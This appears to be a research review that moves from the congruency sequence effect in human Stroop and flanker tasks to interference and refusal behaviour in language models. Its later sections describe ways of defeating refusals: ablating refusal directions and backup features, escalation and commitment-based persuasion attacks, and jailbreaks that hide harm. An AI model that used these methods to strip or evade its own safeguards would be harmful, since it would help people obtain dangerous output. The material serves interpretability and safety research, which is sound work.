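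However, Bugg argued that removing the repetitions from a two-arrow task creates the opposite bias. The only II sequences left are complete reversals, in which the direction people have just ignored becomes the one they must report. People respond slowly to a direction they have just suppressed, which could hide a real increase in control. In a second experiment, Bugg used a larger set of stimuli to avoid complete reversals, and the advantage for II trials returned without any repetition. Other researchers had also found the effect without repetitions in Stroop tasks and in the Simon task, where people might respond to a stimulus's colour while ignoring its position.

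### Learned contingencies

Adding more stimuli reduces repetition but can introduce another problem. Suppose a Stroop task uses four colours and half the trials are congruent. The word "red" then appears in red ink half the time, but in each of the other three colours only a sixth of the time. Participants can learn that "red" most often calls for the answer "red", which speeds up their responses on congruent trials for a reason unrelated to conflict.

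This learning alone would increase interference equally after congruent and incongruent trials. Under the contingency account, which James Schmidt advocates, the advantage of a frequent pairing is also larger just after another frequent pairing. Since the frequent pairings are congruent, interference is larger after congruent trials, as in the Gratton effect. Schmidt and Weissman acknowledge that the reason for this carry-over is unknown.

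The account predicts that the effect will disappear once distractors no longer predict responses and features no longer repeat. Schmidt and De Houwer (2011) removed both confounds, and the effect on response times disappeared in both of their experiments. A more recent model, in *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times based on Bayesian contextual behavioral control*, produces a Gratton effect in a similar way, without a conflict monitor. A congruent trial strengthens the association between the distractor and the response, which speeds up the next congruent trial and slows down the next incongruent one.

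However, the usual way to remove contingencies may itself have weakened the effect. If each of four distractors appears equally often with each of four targets, only a quarter of the trials are congruent. Participants might then keep their attention narrowly focused throughout, leaving little room for adjustment. Researchers also have to discard every trial that repeats a feature, which reduces the amount of data. Even so, Kunde and Wuehr (2006) found the effect in an arrow task with only 25% congruent trials.

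### What remains without the confounds

A better design splits a task with four responses into two tasks with two responses each and alternates between them. In Schmidt and Weissman's arrow experiment, odd-numbered trials used left and right arrows and even-numbered trials up and down arrows, so no arrow or response could repeat from one trial to the next. A left-pointing distractor preceded left and right targets equally often, so it did not favour the congruent response. Half of the trials were congruent, and the four sequences of congruent and incongruent trials were equally common.

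On each trial, five distracting arrows appeared for 133 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 33 milliseconds and then the target. Sixteen people completed 768 trials each. The Gratton effect was clear, at about 21 milliseconds. However, participants might have mentally rotated the arrows, so that an up arrow could serve as a repetition of a left one. Another 16 people therefore did the experiment with words, which cannot be rotated into one another. The effect on response times was again clear, but the effect on errors was no longer significant. Features from two trials back did not influence the effect in either experiment. The result is more persuasive because Schmidt had previously argued that repetitions and contingencies were mainly responsible for the Gratton effect.

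Several earlier experiments with the alternating design, including the one by Mayr and colleagues, had found no effect. Schmidt and Weissman suggested that distractors are easier to control when they appear before the target, as in their task. Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues (2025) examined the question on a much larger scale in *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect*. They combined 311 experiments from 146 studies published between 1992 and 2023, all with healthy young adults and equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials.

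The average standardized effect was 1.28 in experiments that allowed repetitions and 0.95 in the 99 experiments that minimized both repetition and contingency learning. These confounds therefore seem to enlarge the effect without fully explaining it. In those 99 experiments, the size of the effect did not differ significantly between tasks, which counts against the idea that the effect depends on showing the distractors first.

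By the usual conventions, 0.95 is a large effect, but it measures consistency as much as size because it is the average effect divided by its standard deviation across participants. For an experiment like Schmidt and Weissman's, it is roughly √(F/N), where F is the test statistic for the interaction and N is the number of participants. Their arrow experiment gives √(25.97/16) ≈ 1.27. The effect of about 21 milliseconds counts as very large because its standard deviation across participants was only about 16 milliseconds. Across the 203 experiments with suitable data, including some with confounds, the average effect was 29 milliseconds, compared with 54 milliseconds for ordinary interference.

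Publication bias may have inflated the estimates. One test found signs of it, although a standard correction identified no missing studies and left the average unchanged. Lee and colleagues counted the effect as zero in 28 experiments that reported it as nonsignificant without the statistics needed to calculate its size, which makes their estimate more conservative.

The confounds also affect the brain evidence for conflict monitoring. Schmidt and Weissman point out that the scanning and lesion studies linking the anterior cingulate to the Gratton effect used designs with repetitions, contingencies or both. The activity in those studies could partly reflect memory and learning.

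### Adaptation rarely transfers between tasks

If one monitor added up conflict from every source and raised control in general, conflict in a Stroop trial should reduce interference in the next flanker trial. Researchers test this by mixing two tasks and comparing the Gratton effect within a task with the effect across a switch. Lee and colleagues found a standardized effect of 1.54 within tasks and 0.27 between them. The between-task effect was small but significantly above zero.

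Individual studies disagree about whether adaptation transfers between tasks. In 2013, Irene Kan and colleagues reported adaptation between verbal and perceptual tasks, but Balazs Aczel and colleagues found no significant transfer when they repeated the work in 2021. Transfer seems to depend on how similar the conflicts are. When one group varied how much two kinds of conflict had in common, greater overlap produced more transfer, and a separate meta-analysis of adaptation between tasks found the same relationship.

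It is less clear what has to be similar. In a flanker task with colours, Kim and Cho found the effect across two sets of stimuli only when participants made all their responses with the same hand. Schmidt and Weissman's participants showed the effect even though they used different hands for horizontal and vertical arrows. But both sets of arrows involved the same task, judging direction, so people may adjust control for a whole task rather than for particular stimuli or movements.

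This is a problem for the 2001 model, which adjusts attention without identifying the source of the conflict (Hazeltine, Lightman and colleagues, 2011). If adaptation stays mostly within a task, the system needs at least some information about which task caused the conflict. The task-specific conflict signals that Badre describes could provide it.

### The proportion-congruent effect

Stroop interference is smaller in blocks with more incongruent trials. This is the proportion-congruent effect, which Botvinick and colleagues simulated. It resembles the Gratton effect but depends on the makeup of the whole list rather than on the previous trial. Bugg and Smallwood (2016) describe it as consistent with proactive control, which people apply in advance because they expect interference.

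The Gratton effect alone can produce part of this pattern. In a randomly ordered list with 75% congruent trials, three-quarters of the trials follow a congruent one. With the arrow results above, average interference would be 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 64, or about 80 milliseconds. With 25% congruent trials, it would be about 69 milliseconds. So a difference of about 10 milliseconds would appear even if people never noticed how common conflict was.

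Still, the two effects seem to be at least partly separate. Lee and colleagues cite several studies that found each effect without the other, and little or no correlation between them. It is hard to explain why either effect can occur alone if both come from a single feedback loop with one speed of adjustment.

The proportion-congruent effect is also confounded with learning. Researchers can mix two groups of words in one list, so that "red" and "blue" are mostly congruent while "green" and "yellow" are mostly incongruent. Interference is smaller for the mostly incongruent words. Participants cannot know which group will come next, so control applied in advance cannot explain this item-specific effect. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) extended the conflict-monitoring model to individual items and proposed that the list-wide effect might be the same item-specific effect, because a mostly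 incongruent list usually contains mostly incongruent items.

Contingencies may again explain the item-specific effect. If "green" usually appears in yellow ink, the word predicts the answer "yellow", which speeds up responses on those incongruent trials. *The relative attractiveness of distractors and targets affects the coming and going* (Bugg, 2014) found that such learning drove the effect in flanker experiments when the stimuli drew attention to the distractors. Other stimuli produced a qualitatively different effect, so learned contingencies and control may contribute under different conditions.

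### What an experiment must rule out

A study looking for evidence of a conflict monitor has to start by testing the full interaction between previous and current trial congruency, since faster responses on incongruent trials that follow incongruent ones could have other causes. No target, distractor or response should repeat from the trial before, and the researcher should check for influences from two trials back. Each distractor should be equally likely to precede a congruent or an incongruent response. Equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials keep the proportion-congruent effect out of the comparison.

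If the effect survives these controls, something more abstract than a particular letter or pairing carries over from one trial to the next, but it may not be conflict. Participants may expect the same kind of trial to come again. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects* (Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues, 2014) discusses this explanation, which is close to the one Gratton and colleagues gave, under the name "repetition expectancy". Incongruent trials may also feel unpleasant, and that feeling, rather than the conflict, may prompt people to concentrate. Or people may learn the rhythm of their own responses, so that each response prepares them to make the next one at a similar speed.

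Memory could also work at a more abstract level than Mayr or Hommel proposed. In some recent versions of the feature-integration account, people also remember whether a trial was congruent, so a second incongruent trial would bring back the task rules they used on the first. Egner (2014), in *Creatures of habit (and control)*, argues that control and association should therefore not be treated as opposites, and that the Gratton effect combines several levels of learning, from specific stimuli to more general features of the situation. On this view, a design that removes the simplest kinds of learning still leaves more abstract kinds in place.

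To show that conflict is the cause, a researcher would have to vary its strength among incongruent trials while keeping expectations and response times the same. If a monitor drives the adjustment, stronger conflict should reduce interference more on the next trial. The existing data offer little support for this prediction. Across the 203 experiments, Lee and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of ordinary interference and the size of the Gratton effect (r = −0.08). They note that detecting conflict might trigger the adjustment regardless of how strong the conflict is, but in the 2001 model control rises with the amount of conflict. Comparing averages from different experiments is a weak test, because interference in milliseconds also depends on the task and the participants. A stronger test would measure conflict on each trial, for example from competing muscle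 activity, and use it to predict the same person's performance on the next trial.

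## A Stroop test in vision-language models, and how to run one on refusals

Some of these controls are easier to apply to a language model than to a person. Earlier trials can affect a model's answers only if they are in its context, so it cannot learn contingencies over hundreds of trials presented separately. But a model can show conflict adaptation only on a task where conflict interferes with its answers.

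### Do models show Stroop interference?

They do, but the amount varies greatly with the task and the wording of the question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 4,410 conflict tasks. When the models named ink colours in a simple Stroop task, average accuracy was 96.8% on congruent images and 93.1% on incongruent ones, a difference that was not significant. Flanker effects were about as small. Interference was much larger when a written label contradicted a visible property, such as an elated person labelled "miserable", where accuracy fell from 97.1% to 56.2%. (The overall averages for the simpler tasks, 85.2% and 56.7%, are hard to reconcile with this breakdown, in which only one type of task falls that low.)

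The "computation" in the title is the number of parameters, which ranged from 1 to 110 billion in the open models. On simple versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks, interference was clear in small models and almost absent in large ones. On harder versions with a second conflict, small models guessed, while large ones scored above chance on congruent trials and below chance on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this to people who have to answer after a fixed time, who show less interference when that time is longer than about 400 milliseconds. The comparison is loose because larger models also differ in their training. Letting one model reason for longer would be a different test.

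The wording of the prompt can matter as much as size. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, and most tended to report the word instead of the ink. Qwen2-VL 7B named the ink correctly on 60% of incongruent images when asked a short question, but on only 31% when given a longer instruction to ignore the word. Across nine other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

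Teker and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. It identified the ink colour in only about 20% of incongruent images, but in about 78% when scrambled letters replaced the colour word. CLIP could therefore detect the colour, but the word overrode it. Response competition predicts this pattern, since weakening the competing word made correct answers more common.

Interference also occurs without images. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on a written Stroop task, with labels in place of ink colours. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

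Accuracy can hide interference when the model still gets the answer right. In a test by Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, a prompt redefines a familiar word, for example by saying that "doctor" means "forest", and then asks for a related word. The score is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the familiar associate:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

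A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with no strong associations. In this example, the small model Gemma 2 2B scored 16.64 with control words and 8.03 with "doctor". It still strongly favoured the correct answer, but the familiar meaning of "doctor" lowered its score by 8.61. This interference was positive on average in all 11 models tested. A similar score could measure how strongly a model favours refusing over complying.

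### Two words in one image

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether one conflict helps a model handle the next. Each image contained two colour words, side by side or one above the other, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The first word served as the previous trial and the second as the current one. The two words never had the same ink colour or the same meaning, which excludes the simplest kinds of repetition.

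With six colours, this rule allows 630 sequences in each arrangement: 30 CC, 120 CI, 120 IC and 360 II. Hu measured the log probability of the correct second ink colour in 13 open models from four families. In 12 of them, when the second word was incongruent, this log probability was higher if the first word was also incongruent (II) than if it was congruent (CI).

Only Qwen2.5 VL 72B showed the reverse. Hu suspects a ceiling effect, since this model was 100% accurate in every condition. But the 32-billion-parameter version was equally accurate and followed the usual pattern, and a ceiling should shrink the difference, not reverse it. If the models were independent, 12 or more out of 13 would favour II by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Models from the same family are similar, though, so the evidence is weaker than that probability implies.

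Hu did not test the full interaction. Because higher log probabilities are better, it would be:

(CC − CI) − (IC − II)

Hu reports no significance test and compares only CI with II, so an incongruent first word might improve the second answer whether or not the second word is congruent. Conflict monitoring predicts that an incongruent first word will raise the score on incongruent second words but lower it on congruent ones.

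The two words are also not separate trials, because the model receives the whole image, and so both conflicts, before it answers. Only the answers come in sequence, and the first is already in the text when the model generates the second colour name.

That first answer may show the model what the task is. If the word RED is in red ink, "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or to name the ink. If RED is in blue ink, "blue" is correct only if the task is to name the ink. II sequences therefore begin with a clear example of the task, and CI sequences with an ambiguous one. Hu concedes that conflict may have clarified the instructions. Hu's instructions were explicit, but results from Teker and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions may not be enough, because telling Qwen2-VL to ignore the word made it less accurate.

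Testing the interaction would not settle this question, since clarifying the task would also make a model rely less on the meaning of congruent words. A more useful control would start every prompt with clear examples, such as the word "table" in green ink with the answer "green". If the difference between CI and II then disappeared, the first word had probably just clarified the task. Showing the words in separate images on successive turns would also make them real trials.

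### Removing the conflict-modulated features

Hu then looked for the features behind the effect in InternVL 3.5 4B. The method used transcoders, which break down the computation of a feed-forward block into many separate features. Hu grouped features that were active together and found a group in layers 24 and 25 that was more active on II sequences than on CI sequences. Setting these features to zero greatly increased errors on incongruent second words:

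| Sequence | Errors before ablation | Errors after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent after congruent (CI) | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent after incongruent (II) | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on congruent second words hardly changed. The features therefore seem to help the model name the ink when the word competes with it, but they probably don't monitor conflict. In the conflict-monitoring model, conflict is higher on CI trials than on II trials, but Hu selected features with the opposite pattern. These features could apply control, add up the conflict across the whole image, or just indicate that the first word was incongruent.

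The difference in error rates between CI and II sequences also remained after the ablation. The odds of an error were about 8.3 times as high on CI sequences as on II sequences before the ablation and about 5.5 times as high after it, while the gap in error rates grew from 15 to 38 percentage points. If the first word influenced the second answer mainly through these features, removing them should have made the two error rates similar.

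The ablation may also have caused more general damage. Hu describes the features as dense, meaning active in many unrelated contexts, and found no clear interpretation for them. After the ablation, the model sometimes repeated the word "ink" instead of naming the second colour, which it had never done before. General damage might affect incongruent words most, because the model can still get the answer on congruent words by reading. Removing other, equally active features would test this, but Hu reports no such comparison. Another complication is that the transcoders were built for Qwen 3 4B, the language model InternVL is based on, and further training had changed its weights.

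### How earlier turns affect later refusals

Each request in a conversation can serve as a separate trial, which Hu's images don't allow. No published study seems to have tested directly whether a conflict over one request changes how a model handles the next. But several studies have examined how earlier answers influence later ones, and they suggest other explanations for such a change that a test would have to rule out.

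Models tend to repeat what they have just done. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models long series of requests from two refusal benchmarks, with similar requests placed next to each other. The models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal, compared with about 30% to 33% after an answer. When the researchers shuffled the requests, the gap shrank from nearly 60 percentage points to 9 on one benchmark and 4 on the other.

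Simhi and colleagues conclude that refusals carry over when a conversation stays on one topic. But similar requests tend to get similar responses even if the model ignores the conversation, so grouping them by topic could alone have produced much of the apparent carry-over. In a better test with Llama 3.1 8B, they compared responses to the same question after a refusal and after an answer. The difference was about 17 points on one benchmark and 5 on the other. Some carry-over seems to remain, though the earlier questions also differed between the two cases.

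This persistence may not be specific to refusals. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers usually resemble their previous answers closely, whether the earlier conversation was good or bad. But an ordinary first turn may have little effect on how a model processes a harmful request. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), an internal signal related to refusal was active for 93.0% of harmful requests when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed a harmless question on a related topic.

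The closest existing experiment is in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). The final request always asked for a negative opinion that models often decline to give, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. It was either the only request in the conversation or came after a harmless question on the same topic, an extreme request on another topic, or an extreme version of the same request. Jordan designed the extreme requests to be refused, and the models usually refused them. The table shows how often five of the nine models complied with the final request.

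| Model | No earlier turn | After a harmless question, same topic | After an extreme request, other topic | After an extreme version of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

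(The fourth column comes from a second run, in which compliance without an earlier turn differed by about two points at most.)

These results don't fit a simple rule of repetition. Answering a harmless question made all nine models less likely to comply with the next request. An extreme request on another topic made two models more likely to comply and five less likely. The pattern also depended on what the final request asked for. The refused requests from public benchmarks mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When one of these came last, a harmless first question made little difference, but an unrelated refusal generally reduced compliance.

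These results can't show whether models adapt to conflict. The harmless question shared the topic of the final request, but the unrelated refusal did not, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the earlier answer with the effect of changing the subject. An extreme request may also cause little conflict if the model has no strong tendency to comply with it. The final request was always borderline, so the experiment has no equivalent of congruent second trials.

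Other studies have found that earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) used persuasion techniques to raise compliance with requests about making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%, across 126,000 conversations with three models. According to Jordan, the strongest technique was commitment, which adds a scripted act of compliance earlier in the conversation. It raised GPT-5 mini's non-refusal rate from 32.7% to 65.8%. Jordan also cites attacks that escalate from harmless to harmful requests, with average success rates of 84% to 94%.

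If borderline requests make a model more cautious, gradual escalation should become harder with each step. The success of these attacks suggests that any such effect is weak or outweighed by something else. But escalation changes more than the amount of earlier conflict. The requests usually build on one another, and the conversation may make the final one look more benign. In that case, the attack would succeed because the model failed to recognize the request as harmful.

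### A refusal-sequence experiment

A researcher could test for conflict adaptation using conversations with two requests, each either plain or borderline. A plain request clearly calls for either an answer or a refusal, while a borderline request makes the model tend toward both. The borderline requests should include harmful ones that look innocent, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound alarming, which it should answer. The plain requests should include both obviously harmful and harmless ones. Without this mix, the researcher couldn't distinguish better control from greater caution, which also produces more refusals.

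The basic measurement is a refuse-versus-comply score, taken just before the model answers the second request:

R = log P(typical refusal openings) − log P(typical compliant openings)

The margin for the correct response, M, is R if the model should refuse and −R if it should answer. Writing P for plain and B for borderline, with the first request first, the adaptation effect is:

(M_PP − M_PB) − (M_BP − M_BB)

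Suppose the four margins are 6.0 for PP, 1.0 for PB, 5.5 for BP and 2.0 for BB. A borderline second request lowers the margin by 5.0 after a plain request but by only 3.5 after a borderline one, so the adaptation effect is 1.5. If the model simply became more cautious after any borderline request, R would rise equally for plain and borderline second requests, and the increase would cancel out when one margin is subtracted from the other.

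The researcher should also report the two log probabilities in R separately, because the score can change when refusal becomes stronger, compliance becomes weaker, or both. The researcher must also read the full replies, since a reply can open politely and then refuse. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so the main experiment would need open models. Repeated sampling would be a rougher alternative for the others.

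The two requests should share no distinctive wording, framing or format. The researcher should also control the model's first reply, because it stays in the context and the model could copy its opening words, much as a participant might press the same button twice. The researcher could supply scripted replies of similar length that avoid the openings used to calculate R. Half of the plain first requests and half of the borderline ones should receive a refusal, to separate the effect of conflict from that of the previous answer. The model would still process the borderline request before the scripted reply, so the conflict would remain.

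Topics should range from closely related to unrelated. In people, adaptation transfers only weakly between tasks, and the carry-over that Simhi and colleagues found almost disappeared when they shuffled the topics. An effect limited to related topics could come from remembering particular content, so an effect across unrelated topics would be better evidence of a general change in control, much like adaptation between horizontal and vertical arrows. Starting some conversations with the rules for refusing, along with examples, would test whether a borderline first request merely clarifies those rules.

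The researcher must also check that the first request causes conflict. A borderline request may look difficult to a person but lead to missed recognition or a blocked link in the model, so that no responses compete. Like entropy, R does not distinguish two strong responses from two weak ones, so this check requires measurements from inside the model.

The possible explanations then make different predictions about a borderline second request. The first two columns of predictions compare a borderline first request with a plain one.

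| Explanation | Harmful request that looks innocent | Harmless request that sounds alarming | Effect of the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict adaptation | More refusals | Fewer refusals | None needed |
| General caution | More refusals | More refusals | None needed |
| Clearer instructions | More refusals | Fewer refusals | None needed, but the effect shrinks when every prompt states the rules |
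| Repetition | No difference on average | No difference on average | The model tends to repeat its last answer, even after a plain request |
| Commitment | Fewer refusals if the model complied before | Fewer refusals if the model complied before | Complying with a borderline request matters more than answering a plain one |

For harmful requests, commitment has the opposite effect to adaptation, because the first conflict makes the model less likely to refuse the second request. A model could plausibly learn this from ordinary text, where people tend to act consistently with what they have already said. Adaptation and commitment could occur together and partly cancel out, so the analysis should separate first requests that the model refused from those it answered.

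If adaptation did appear, researchers could then vary the strength of the first conflict while keeping the second request the same. Human studies largely lack this kind of evidence, and it would be easier to get from a model because researchers can measure the conflict for each request.

The experiment would need many different requests. In Jordan's data, the effect of an earlier refusal varied so much between requests that repeating the same requests added little. With Opus 5, increasing the repetitions from one to ten for each of 60 requests narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points, while increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60, with ten repetitions each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7 points. The adaptation effect combines four averages instead of two, so detecting an effect of similar size would probably take even more requests.

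## The refusal direction

Most researchers who measure refusal inside a model start from a single direction in the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

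### Deriving and testing the direction

The method compares a model's activity on two sets of requests. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the residual stream just before the reply, at the markers that chat software inserts after the user's message. For each layer l and marker position i, they computed a difference in means:

r(l, i) = average of x(l, i) over harmful requests − average of x(l, i) over harmless requests

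Here x(l, i) is the residual-stream vector at that layer and position. Anything the two sets share, such as the form of an instruction, roughly cancels out. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position. The researchers used another 32 requests of each kind to pick the best one. Removing it had to prevent refusals and adding it had to cause them, while otherwise changing the model's behavior as little as possible.

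The researchers removed the direction by deleting the part of each vector that lay along it, at every layer and token. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after the removal they refused almost none. Scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, although the models did slightly worse on a test about common misconceptions. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

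But the direction does not explain everything that keeps a model from complying. With the direction removed, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of a second set of 159 requests. Llama 2 7B gave them to 79.9% without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) but to only 22.6% with its default one, so something else in Llama 2 must have prevented many of the harmful answers.

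It is also unclear what the direction represents. The harmful requests differed from the harmless ones both in content and in how the model responded to them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

### One decision or two opposed pushes?

The main difficulty for the conflict account is that a single direction gives a single number, which could reflect either one decision or what remains after two opposed tendencies have partly cancelled out.

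The number is the projection of the residual stream onto the direction, which measures how far the vector extends along it. Because the model's components add their outputs to the stream, the projection is also a sum:

projection = r̂ · x = Σ r̂ · (output of component k)

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length one, and the sum includes the token's initial vector. Positive contributions push the model towards refusing, and negative ones push it away from refusing. In the invented example below, the model refuses if the projection is above 3.

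| Request | Push towards refusing | Push away from refusing | Projection | Product of the two pushes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | Refuses |
| Harmless request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answers |
| Jailbreak A | 7 | 6 | 1 | 42 | Answers |
| Jailbreak B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Answers |

The two jailbreaks have the same projection onto the refusal direction for different reasons. Under jailbreak A, the push toward refusal is as strong as for the plain request, but an opposing push almost cancels it, as in response competition. Under jailbreak B, there is hardly any push toward refusal. The product of the two pushes, which works like the energy measure in the conflict-monitoring model, is 42 under A and 2 under B.

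To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to measure each component's contribution, add up the positive and negative ones separately, and compare the totals with those for the plain and harmless requests. The researcher could then test the explanation causally by removing only the negative contributions. The projection would rise to 7 for jailbreak A, so the model would refuse, but only to 2 for jailbreak B, so it would still answer.

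Arditi and colleagues did measure contributions when they studied how one attack lowered the projection in Qwen 1.8B. But they focused on the eight attention heads that contributed most towards refusal, so their results give little evidence about contributions against it.

Even a full set of contributions could miss some of the competition. If the tendency to help is equally strong for harmful and harmless requests, it cancels out in the difference in means and may be absent from the refusal direction. A component can also oppose refusal indirectly, for example by keeping an attention head from picking up the harmful words. The positive total would then fall, and the case would look like jailbreak B.

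### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the direction represents. They included requests that models handled wrongly, both harmful ones the models answered and harmless ones they refused. They compared the models' activity at the last token of the request with that at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers.

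When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, its state resembled that for requests it normally answers. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The state at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the state at the end of the prompt whether the model is about to refuse.

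Subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone are not enough to tell whether the two directions do different things.

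The researchers therefore designed a reply-inversion test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model thus had to report harm with an affirmative word, although refusals usually begin with a negative one. The table shows the typical answers.

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
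|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases, while the refusal direction led to "No" whether or not the request was harmful.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm is less certain. In their test, "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also the word that the refusal direction would favour. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers confirmed that "refusal" in this test just meant answering "No". They also suggested that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. It may therefore represent a way of starting a reply more than a decision to decline.

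The harmfulness direction has a weakness too, because it may partly reflect how a request ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) derived harmfulness directions at the same position in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the last token of the request explained the projections. Harmful and harmless requests in a dataset may end differently, for example with or without a full stop, and a difference in means will pick this up. Punctuation could account for some of the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found, but it is less likely to explain their steering results, in which the direction changed the model's answer about harm.

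Zhao and colleagues then found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harm signal remained strong for some types of jailbreak. *Robust Harmful Features* (2026) likewise describes harm-related activity that persists under attack.

Zhao and colleagues report that a classifier based on the harm signal inside Qwen2 identified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, identified 17.8%. So in most of these cases, Qwen2 had represented the harm in some form and complied anyway. This result is especially relevant because persuasive rewording still works on recent models and might do so by making a request look benign. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal.

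### More than one refusal direction

Refusal turned out to involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

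Many directions met these conditions, and they formed cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are perpendicular directions that each control refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

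Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute new features from what remains. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. So they searched for directions that did not affect each other in any layer, and found several. Each had a smaller effect than the one before, but removing at least four of them together from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers than removing the original direction.

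An optimizer might find directions that can control refusal but that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers successfully optimized prompts to weaken one of the independent directions. Text input can therefore affect this direction, but it remains unclear how much the model relies on it for everyday requests.

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions overlapped but were clearly distinct.

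Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. As the strength increased, models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how models refused, such as whether they cited the law or said they didn't understand.

Removing the directions gave a different result. On Gemma 2 9B, no single direction reversed more than 14.1% of the refusals in a shared test set, whereas a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. On Qwen 7B, single directions reversed between 0.9% and 73.5%, and the mixed one 87.1%. (Elsewhere, Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.8% for that direction on Gemma.)

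Many directions therefore seem sufficient to cause refusal, but few seem necessary. This would make sense if several signals fed into the same refusal behaviour. Joad and colleagues broke the directions down into smaller features and did find a core that all the categories shared, along with features specific to one or a few categories.

For the conflict account, this means a low projection onto one refusal direction does not prove that refusal is inactive, because a second refusal signal may still be present. But the cones contain only directions that promote refusal, so they are not evidence of a competing signal promoting compliance.

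### Backup features

Some refusal features become active only after others have been removed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, which break an activity vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of 861 harmful requests, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and looked for a small set whose removal made the model comply. They found such sets for 33% of the requests on Gemma and 70% on Llama.

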